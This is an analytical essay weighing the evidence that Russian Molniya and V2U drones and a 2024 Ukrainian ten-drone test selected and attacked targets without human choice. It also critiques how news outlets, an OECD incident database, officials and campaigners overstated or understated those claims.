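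If only the drone's model had been known, the likely conclusion would have been that a person chose the target. Volunteers and civilian engineers developed the Molniya, and the state began to mass-produce it after it had proved useful at the front. In the mass-produced versions that Bondar describes, an operator picks the target and locks onto it, and the computer only maintains the lock. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) likewise says that a standard Molniya, with a range of up to 40 kilometres, normally needs an operator and a radio link. A Jetson in such a drone could be there only to track a target that the operator had chosen. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* notes that both armies had until then used AI mainly for this "last mile", after a pilot had selected the target.

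The missing antennas distinguish the new drones from the standard ones. The new drones had a camera but no evident way to send its picture to an operator or receive a command. Investigators had also found this combination before 6 July, so an antenna torn off in a single crash doesn't explain it.

Radio silence is evidence about the flight that killed people, which the wreckage of other drones can't provide. An explosion can destroy an antenna, so the fatal drone's wreckage may not show whether it had a transmitter, and the silence helps investigators judge whether it did. If they already knew for certain that it had none, the silence would add almost nothing.

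Six silent drones may be no stronger evidence than one, because a monitor could miss them all for the same reason. For a monitor that misses 30 per cent of piloted drones, as in the earlier invented example, one silent drone has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. If the misses were independent, the monitor would miss all six piloted drones with a probability of 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007, and the ratio would be nearly 1,400. If the monitor was tuned to the wrong band, however, it would miss all six together, and the ratio would stay at 3.3. This is a real possibility with Molniyas, since ZN.UA mentions an earlier warning from Beskrestnov that Russia had begun flying them on frequencies that most detectors don't cover. The published accounts don't give the bands that the air defence crews were monitoring on 6 July.

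The drones were probably not controlled by optical fibre, although that would explain both the silence and the missing antennas. Beskrestnov said in early July that Russia was already testing a fibre-controlled Molniya, according to Euromaidan Press. But the drones that specialists described carried only a camera and a computer, a spool of fibre is hard to overlook, and six fibre-controlled drones would have left six cables across the city. Meduza's list of the investigators' reasons doesn't include a search for cable, though, and a statement that nobody had found any would have been useful.

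The terrain images help to explain how an unpiloted plywood drone could reach a gas station in a city despite jamming. But they also give the Jetson a reason to be on board other than choosing targets, so on their own they make the computer weaker evidence of target selection.

The evidence so far fits a drone that dives at a stored position. A gas station doesn't move, so planners could have entered its coordinates, loaded images of the route and launched the drone with no radio link. The wreck would contain a Jetson, a camera, terrain images and no antennas, and the drone would have sent no radio signals in flight. These findings are good evidence against a remote pilot, but they are about equally likely whether software selected the target or a person entered a point on a map.

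The code distinguishes between these two explanations. According to Meduza, Ukrainian experts said it showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, apparently including propane tanks. A drone that only dives at coordinates doesn't need to detect propane tanks, so this case is much stronger than one that rests on a Jetson alone. If the experts described the code correctly, it comes close to establishing that the weapon could select targets.

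The published descriptions leave out the most important part of the code, the path from a detection to a dive. They also omit what the drone would do if it found nothing on its list. A cautious developer might have programmed it to dive at the stored position anyway, and then the same drone could attack one station by its own selection and the next by coordinates. A smaller uncertainty is that dev.ua describes "target templates" instead of kinds of target. That is probably loose wording, but a template could also be a picture of one particular tank, which would mean a person had chosen the tank before launch.

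### Which drone the investigators read

The investigators examined wreckage from the fatal drone and from other Molniyas that struck the city. Accounts differ slightly on which drone's computer they read. Meduza attributes the unencrypted module to "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which could mean any of several. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that modules from this attack and from intact test drones were readable. Since about six drones flew together, a module from this attack may not have come from the fatal one. The Insider reports that experts found the Jetsons in the wreckage of other Russian drones.

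Officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to detonate, and the reporters photographed the module in each. Neither was the fatal drone, and Meduza notes that the article doesn't show that drone's remains. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, which answered TechRadar's doubt about the chip, but only for those two drones.

If the code came from another drone, its value as evidence depends on how similar the drones were. They came from the same short campaign and apparently had the same unusual hardware, so it's reasonable to expect similar software. But developers change software most often during tests, sometimes between flights, and they may fly two versions to compare them. A class for propane tanks in a drone recovered in June would therefore be weaker evidence about 6 July than the same class in one of the six.

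The drones whose modules investigators can read may also be unusual. Beskrestnov said that the intercepted Molniya had a separate circuit to blow it up when somebody opened the top cover. The readable modules must therefore have come from drones that had no such circuit, or in which it failed or a technician disabled it. The developers might have left the computer unencrypted because they expected the circuit to destroy it before anyone could read it.

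Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions a log among the data that investigators recovered. A log entry showing that the software had picked an object seconds before the crash would be far better evidence of an autonomous engagement than the code. The drone may never have kept a log, since it wasn't going to return.

All the examiners were Ukrainian, and Ukraine, as a party to the war, has an interest in showing that Russia uses reckless weapons and still obtains Western chips for them. The Insider reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced on 12 August that it had found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile. The module was made in March 2025, well after the export restrictions had begun. Ukraine's interest does not make the findings false. Letting foreign reporters photograph the wreckage would have been risky if the story were invented, and Nvidia's confirmation came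 from outside Ukraine. But a photograph of a module is evidence only about the hardware, so readers have to rely on the Ukrainian experts' account of the terrain images and the code.

Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident when Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* appeared in August. Like Turkey's denials over Libya, that silence is weak evidence either way. Nvidia told Gizmodo that the modules are consumer products and that it cannot track them after sale, which doesn't help establish what the computer did in the strike.

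Bondar, whose earlier report for CSIS had concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, went further and said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." His statement fits what the code was apparently designed to do, but it is less clear whether a machine had made such a decision before this crash.

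### What the drone was doing when it hit the wall

Tom's Hardware writes that the drone failed to clear the apartment building, while The Insider writes that it failed to manoeuvre around the building. Both say the drone had already selected its target, but neither gives separate evidence for this. The investigators may have inferred it from the code and the destination.

The geometry of the approach gives a reason for doubt. A drone that flies straight at an object it can see shouldn't hit a building in between, because the building would block its view. To see a tank on the ground over a roof, the drone has to be above

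minimum height = building height × (drone's distance from tank / building's distance from tank)

Suppose the building was 27 metres high and the tank stood 50 metres behind it. At 300 metres in front of the building, the drone would be 350 metres from the tank and would need to be at least 27 × 350 / 50 = 189 metres up to see it over the roof. At 100 metres in front, it would need to be at least 81 metres up. Below those heights, it could have seen the tank only past the side of the building, or not at all.

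The drone could have hit the building for several reasons. It may still have been following its stored route, flying too low, before its software had selected a target. It may have seen the tank earlier, lost it behind the building and kept going. It may have locked onto the tank over the roof or round the corner and then sunk or drifted into the wall, which is plausible for a light aircraft with a heavy warhead. Or the software may have mistaken something on the wall, such as an air-conditioning unit, for an object on its target list.

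The classification depends on which of these happened. If the drone was still navigating, it crashed on the way to an attack, and neither a person nor the software had selected what it hit. If it had selected a tank and missed, the software chose a target but the drone hit something else. If the software mistook what it hit for a target, then it did select the thing the drone struck. Only this last case has all the parts of an autonomous engagement, and on the published evidence it is probably the least likely, because an ordinary collision needs no recognition error.

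Investigators could narrow down the possible explanations without the drone's memory. The height of the mark on the wall and the angle of impact would show whether the drone was flying level or diving. If its path, extended past the wall, led to the tanks, that would suggest it had locked onto them. A level path along the stored route would suggest a navigation error. Footage from a nearby camera might show a late turn.

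The headlines left out all of this. The two claims in the title of Katola (2026), *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, could both be true, but the three people who died were not the target. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, calls the case "confirmed" and states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to the investigators, people selected the station and the drone did not reach it. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) has an equally firm headline, but its text presents the claim as something experts believe.

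None of this makes the drone less dangerous. A pilot might have seen the building in time and pulled up, though piloted drones also hit the wrong building. If the drone had no link, nobody could have tried to steer it away.

### A gas station or a tank at a gas station

If the drone had cleared the building and hit a propane tank, people would have chosen the station and software the tank. Whether the weapon selected its target would then depend on whether the station or the tank counts as the target.

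There is a good case that the target was the station. Armies choose a facility to attack and then pick an aim point, the spot where a hit will do the most damage. Tom's Hardware uses the term "aim point" for what the Molniya's software was to choose. If a crew selects a ship and the missile steers for the middle of the hull, few people would say that the missile selected its target. The tanks are fixed parts of the station, and a planner could have found them on a satellite photograph before launch. Trucks at a depot, by contrast, may have arrived after the planners last looked. Under the American directive, the tanks at one named station could well be a "specific target group" that an operator had selected. The reading that the Geneva chair put on record gives the same result if the planners had identified those tanks themselves.

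The opposing argument is that the drone itself chooses what to hit when it arrives. Nobody has designated a particular tank, so the software looks for anything that resembles one, which might include a gas cylinder behind the café next door or a tanker lorry waiting at the lights. A gas station also contains pumps, parked cars and people, so the drone's choice may determine who dies. Calling that choice an aim point makes it sound like a technical detail. The aim-point argument would also let a commander send a drone to "the harbour district" and describe every vehicle it hit there as an aim point on the district. The argument clearly fails once a site is large enough, and those who accept it for a gas station need to say how large that is.

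Two software settings would help greatly in deciding between these readings: the area in which the drone may accept a detection, and the list of object classes it may attack. A drone that navigates by terrain images may arrive tens of metres off course, so the software would have to find the tank again even if a planner had picked it in advance. If the program accepts only tanks within, say, 30 metres of that tank's stored position, it is correcting a navigation error, and the person chose the target. If it may dive at any of several kinds of object within half a kilometre, the weapon selects the target. An examiner with a working copy of the program could test this by adding a tanker lorry across the street to the simulated scene and checking whether the drone attacks it.

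The published accounts don't give either setting. Meduza refers to the "kinds of targets" that the code showed and gives propane tanks as an example, so the list probably had more than one entry. It also says that the drone picks its final target "on its own" as it approaches. The second reading therefore seems better, because software that can choose between kinds of object does more than refine a planner's aim. If the search area was narrow, the first reading could still be the better one.

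The weapon is easier to classify than the attack. The characterisation in paragraph 25 of the Geneva group's report depends on what a system can do, and a Molniya that can find a tank inside a small area could presumably search a larger area if its crew changed a setting. It could therefore fall within the characterisation even if the planners on 6 July knew exactly which tank they wanted to hit.

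## How other findings have been overstated and understated

Most claims about autonomous drones rest on less evidence than the investigators had in Zaporizhzhia. Often the only evidence is a list of parts or one person's account to a reporter. Some people overstate what such evidence shows and others understate it. A government may well overstate it when describing its enemy's weapons and understate it when describing its own.

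### Capability reported as use

In March 2023 the Ukrainian military showed the inside of a captured Lancet, which contained a Jetson TX2, an older relative of the Orin. The Institute for Science and International Security later wrote, in the summary of its report on the drone's parts, that this module enables the Lancet to "autonomously seek and track specific objects" alone or in groups. In the body of the report, the institute qualifies this, writing that the Lancet has "purported" AI capabilities and can "reportedly" attack by itself in groups. Its source for the group attacks is a Forbes article about a new "swarming" version, apparently the same version that the institute said had left no evidence of use in combat.

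Other details in the report suggest that people were choosing the targets. A crew of two operates the Lancet, and Ukrainian officials had noticed that Lancets struck while Russian reconnaissance drones were working nearby. The institute also says designers could program the module to pick out possible targets and relay them to an operator on the ground. By February 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Western experts doubted that the Lancet could reliably recognise objects at all. The dismantled drone proves only that at least one Lancet carried a computer able to run recognition software. Someone who read only the summary could easily think that Lancets were already finding and attacking targets by themselves.

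In mid-2025, Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov made a much bolder claim about the MS001, an upgraded Shahed. He wrote on LinkedIn that the drone "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands" and selects the most valuable target it can find. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes the post and attributes the claim to him in its headline, but its text states as fact that the drone "actually thinks".

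The article supports this with Klochkov's list of five technologies: a Jetson Orin, a thermal camera, a jam-resistant satellite navigation unit, programmable chips and a radio modem. The thermal camera would help software find vehicles at night, but it would also help a pilot or a navigation program. Klochkov says the modem is for telemetry and communication within a group of drones. He may be right, but the modem is also a reason to check whether a person could have steered the drone. A parts list can't show whether the software ranks targets by value. If Klochkov's list is correct, Russia was testing a Shahed that could have run target-selection software. He may have known more, but the article mentions no strike in which the drone chose what it hit.

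Ukraine's military intelligence agency was more careful in August 2026, when its specialists found a Jetson in the S-71M Monokhrom, a Russian air-launched cruise missile. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* quotes the agency as saying that the component "may indicate" the use of artificial intelligence. A module alone can't show much more than that, and even if the missile uses AI, it may only help with navigation.

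The agency identified 35 electronic components in the missile, including some from the passive radar seeker that Russia has begun to fit to Geran-2 drones. If the S-71M has a working seeker of this kind, it might be able to select a radar as its target without using the Jetson. The agency also used the discovery to argue for tighter sanctions. Its caution did not weaken that argument, because an American computer in a Russian missile is a failure of export controls whatever the computer was doing.

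### Testimony reported as confirmation

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who described a test of ten drones two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, crews had programmed the quadcopters to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

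This is fairly good evidence of the mode. A manufacturer knows what its software does after launch and whether the drone has a radio, which an outsider would struggle to learn from wreckage. His account is specific, and awkward for his hosts, since he gave it at a press event held by the Ukrainian embassy. But it is unclear whether he was at the launch, which dev.ua attributes to the military, and without a link to the drones, nobody could check that each one had switched modes when it was supposed to. His testimony is therefore better evidence of how the drones were set up than of what each one did.

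The evidence that the drones were in autonomous mode is much stronger than the evidence of who or what they hit. They had no link to an operator, which makes the autonomous mode convincing but also means that nobody watched the attack. The dead soldiers and the truck were on a heavily contested part of the front, where artillery, mines or other drones could have hit them earlier. If one drone hit each of the two soldiers and one hit the truck, seven drones would remain unaccounted for. Some may have hit the same target, but others may have crashed or found nothing. Kokhanovskyy's remark that "everything it sees will be killed" describes what the drones were meant to do, and the later flight didn't show that they had done it.

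The later flight is weaker evidence of a hit the more often a similar flight would find the same thing anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that piloted drones would find dead soldiers and a wrecked truck 90 per cent of the time if the ten drones had hit somebody, and 30 per cent if they had hit nobody. The likelihood ratio is 3, which would raise even odds to a probability of 75 per cent. A photograph of the same ground taken just before the launch, showing no bodies and no wreck, might lower the 30 per cent to 3. The ratio would then be 30 and the probability about 97 per cent. None of the published accounts mentions such a photograph.

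It is uncertain whether the drones killed the soldiers as he described, but if they did, the attack is easier to classify than the one on the gas station. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* (craigssmith) describes people choosing only an area and leaving the software to attack whatever it recognised there. Nobody had picked those soldiers or that truck, so this would be an autonomous engagement under nearly any definition.

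That doubt soon disappeared from some of the retellings. New Scientist's own headline stated as fact that autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. Two days later, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) said a manufacturer "has confirmed" the deaths, though it added "if true" further down. Journalists often use "confirmed" when somebody involved has acknowledged something, but many readers will think somebody else has checked it. Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* calls this the first confirmed death of its kind and reports one drone instead of ten. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an AI-generated entry in its incident database, also calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat.

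The database's labels may have contributed to the error. It classifies events as incidents if an AI system has caused harm and as hazards if one could. An unverified report of deaths doesn't fit well under either label. The entry classifies the test as an incident on the grounds that the drones killed people, which is the part of the story with the weakest evidence.

Other coverage reported the claim accurately in few words. The headline of ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) marks it as unconfirmed with the German word "soll", meaning "is said to have". dev.ua put a question mark in its headline and noted reports from 2023 of Ukrainian drones that had found and attacked vehicles without help. If those reports are right, the 2024 test was at most a first for attacks on people. In August, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield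 AI?* described Kokhanovskyy's statements as still "the only evidence" of soldiers dying in this way. All the other articles about the test rely on him too, so their number doesn't make his account more credible.

### A general policy used as proof about one attack

Turkey had answered the UN panel's claims about Libya with a general assurance, and Ukrainian officials did much the same over the 2024 test. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, reports that the military did not answer New Scientist's questions about the incident, while officials at a news conference said that humans make the final decision. InternetUA adds that a Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. His statement is useful testimony about his own pilots, but it doesn't show what another unit did near Bakhmut two years earlier.

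The policy is also less definite than it sounds. UNITED24 Media reports that current defence ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stage, but the same article says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports that in early 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, described human control as a "common vision" without any formal strategy or law behind it. The 2026 rules may therefore not have existed in 2024, or may have existed only as a habit.

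Bondar gave a better reason to think people were choosing most targets, which is that the armed forces didn't trust the software. In one case it had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the error concluded that they couldn't leave such decisions to a machine. That experience gives an army a practical reason to keep a person involved, whatever its rules are, so it lowers the prior probability that any given Ukrainian strike was autonomous. The distrust is much less relevant to a test whose purpose was to try the software without a person.

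Kokhanovskyy's account fits the policy quite well. He told New Scientist that the project had gone no further because of the existing restrictions, so the rules may have stopped a second test without preventing the first. The officials' statement supports the claim that Ukrainian crews normally choose their targets. Saying that a person chose the targets in this test would have meant contradicting what Kokhanovskyy said about the missing link, and there is no report that the officials did so.

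Some critics think such a rule means little even when crews follow it. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that having a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. A hurried approval is still a human choice, but his objection is a good reason to ask what the operator saw and did, not just whether a rule existed.

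### Missing proof treated as proof of a human decision

On 25 August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new rules on autonomous weapons. Keaten's Associated Press report, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), said that the two organisations had not confirmed the use of such weapons on the battlefield. Euronews' *UN and Red Cross warn risks have intensified* (2026) stated more broadly that there had been "no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons" to date. A day earlier, the OECD database had listed the Zaporizhzhia deaths as one of the first confirmed cases.

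The AP's wording is the most useful of the three because it specifies who has not confirmed what. Euronews' sentence may be true by a strict standard of confirmation, but it also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Patriot battery that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003 without an order to fire might count as one.

Anyone who concludes from a lack of confirmed cases that people must have chosen the targets understates the possibility that weapons did. Small Wars Journal pointed out in August that weapons without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds behind. Investigators would therefore often fail to prove an autonomous engagement even if one had taken place. They would usually find no proof of autonomy after a piloted attack either, so the lack of proof hardly changes the odds that an attack was autonomous.

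Missing evidence counts for more when the thing would have been easy to notice. Since 2021 the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted swarms in which software divides tasks among several aircraft, including a large combat drone that would command up to ten small ones. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used these swarms in the war, and Ukrainian military personnel who spoke to CSIS had not seen any either. Russia has been willing to try half-finished weapons in combat, so Bondar concluded that the swarms had probably never got beyond the concept stage. The argument is sound because soldiers would probably notice one large drone directing ten others. It would not work for a single drone that hit a truck, because soldiers wouldn't notice whether software or a pilot had picked the target.

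### An assessment extended past its date

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War on 2 June 2025, found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used drones with AI and machine learning "at scale". Ten months later, Bondar's report for CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns how widely drones with AI were used and the second concerns whether Russia had fielded a fully autonomous one at all.

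| | Institute for the Study of War | Bondar |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | April 2026 |
| Question | Had either army used AI drones at scale? | Had Russia fielded a fully autonomous drone? |
| Evidence about the V2U | Reports of test flights in groups of two to six | V2Us recovered without modems in late 2025, and reported behaviour in flight |
| Answer | Not yet | Likely |

The institute's paper describes a drone that must be the V2U, judging by its coloured wings and Jetson module, and reports that it selects targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike. The paper also mentions a Ukrainian "mother drone", carrying two smaller attack drones, that was said to have flown its first autonomous missions in May. Citing the paper's title as evidence that no drone had chosen a target by June 2025 therefore overlooks these examples. The title is even weaker evidence about an attack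 in 2026, because the institute expected both armies to keep testing and thought they might soon use AI drones for particular tasks such as striking aircraft or armoured vehicles.

The institute's judgement about scale is still open to question, because "not at scale" describes the number of proven uses better than the number of drones launched. The institute repeated an estimate that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day, or roughly 900 to 1,500 a month. If that estimate was right, Russia was launching V2Us more often than it later launched the Lancet, one of its best-known loitering munitions, for which Bondar gives about 400 launches in September 2025. The institute treated the V2U flights as tests, and it may have been right to, since nobody knew in how many of them the software was choosing targets.

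Bondar's "likely" is a fair word for a drone that had recognition software and, by late 2025, no modem, but the introduction to the same report drops it and says the war has revealed fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. The summary lists "independent target selection" among observed behaviours, but observers can see only a dive and have to infer who selected the target. The summary also mentions "resulting civilian casualties", which is hard to reconcile with Bondar's later description of the Zaporizhzhia attack as the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, unless the earlier casualties were wounded or poorly documented. The more careful version of the finding is that Russia had V2Us that could probably select targets with no possibility of human intervention, and that some of them probably did.

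Forecasts can be overstated in the same way. In April 2026, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* (Gatopoulos and Arhirova) quoted the head of Ukraine's new military AI centre, Danylo Tsvok, who thought that full integration of AI across the battlefield might be several years away. He could be right even if Kokhanovskyy's ten drones had already killed people in 2024. Bondar's remark to Nover in early 2025 that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment" is also compatible with the test, since a single secret trial is not a deployment.

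### Who gains from each error

A country at war has reasons to exaggerate its enemy's autonomy and play down its own. It can point to an enemy drone that hunts by itself when arguing for sanctions, foreign aid and faster purchases at home. Klochkov ended his post on the MS001 by complaining that Ukraine was "fighting inertia", and he seemed particularly frustrated with slow procurement. When discussing its own drones, Ukraine's government has to consider its allies and its position at the talks in Geneva, where it has supported resolutions on the human role in the use of force. According to Small Wars Journal, Kyiv is unlikely ever to confirm the 2024 test. We would expect this silence whether or not the test killed anyone.

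Manufacturers' interests change with the audience. Kronshtadt advertised autonomy to buyers for years, although its Orion drone turned out to be conventionally piloted, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. STM stressed the operator's button when journalists asked about Libya. Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. A story about a successful test helps him make that case. The story may be true, but the claim that benefits him most, that the drones worked, has the least evidence.

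The press treats such a story as news because it reports a "first". An editor can report the first killing by an autonomous drone only once, so it is tempting to publish before anyone has checked the claim. Later outlets have little chance of checking it when the only witness has already spoken to someone else, but they can still repeat the qualifications along with the quotations, as ntv and dev.ua did.

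Campaigners for a treaty benefit if people believe that the weapons are already killing, and some have gone beyond the evidence. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, from a civil society organisation, states that such weapons are "being deployed in Ukraine", and mentions them alongside algorithmic target lists in Gaza. Evidence that an algorithm suggests targets is not evidence that a weapon attacks without a person choosing. AFP (2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council five days after the New Scientist interview that the reality of lethal autonomous weapons "is now upon us". Türk may have meant that armies were developing them, which is true. AFP's examples were of drone attacks in general, and most drones have pilots. In August the Secretary-General and the ICRC's president were more restrained, saying the world was "dangerously close" to machines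 targeting people on their own.

Human Rights Watch has often been careful on this point. Its *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns of a slide "from which there is no return", a prediction that doesn't depend on an autonomous killing having already happened. Bonnie Docherty, the organisation's senior arms adviser, similarly wrote of the need "to avoid a future of automated killing" in International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. When she addressed the expert group in Geneva on 1 September 2026, a week after the news about Zaporizhzhia, she began with the merits of the draft text, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, which had treated the UN report on Libya as proof, was frank about its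 lack of progress. In Global Issues' *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2025), its representative said states were nowhere near negotiating a treaty, although she called the chair's draft text promising.

### Why campaigners don't want to wait for proof

Campaigners have a serious argument against waiting for a proven attack before regulating. Human Rights Watch called for a treaty in November 2012 in *Losing Humanity*, which Common Dreams (2012) described as the first major publication on fully autonomous weapons by a non-governmental organisation. Fourteen years later, states still have no mandate to negotiate a treaty. If they wait for proof of an autonomous killing before they begin, armies may have many more years to buy the weapons, train with them and come to depend on them. Small Wars Journal, which opposes relying on a binding total ban, agrees that reversing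 course would be extremely hard once such weapons had proved effective in combat.

Proof may also come very late or not at all. Kokhanovskyy's test became public after two years, and only because he chose to talk about it. The weapons that worry campaigners most have no operator link, so they leave the fewest records. An army that kept no logs would find it easiest to avoid a rule that depended on proof of use.

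The campaigners' argument is convincing as an argument about regulation, because states can test what a weapon can do without waiting for it to kill someone. Opponents can reply that rules written too early may ban useful weapons or miss the harmful ones. But that objection is to the wording of a treaty, and proof that a particular drone chose to attack a particular truck would do little to answer it. The campaigners' argument also doesn't make any past attack more likely to have been autonomous. If campaigners repeat weak claims as confirmed, a manufacturer who wants looser rules can cite the same claims as evidence that the weapons are already in use and that a ban would come too late.
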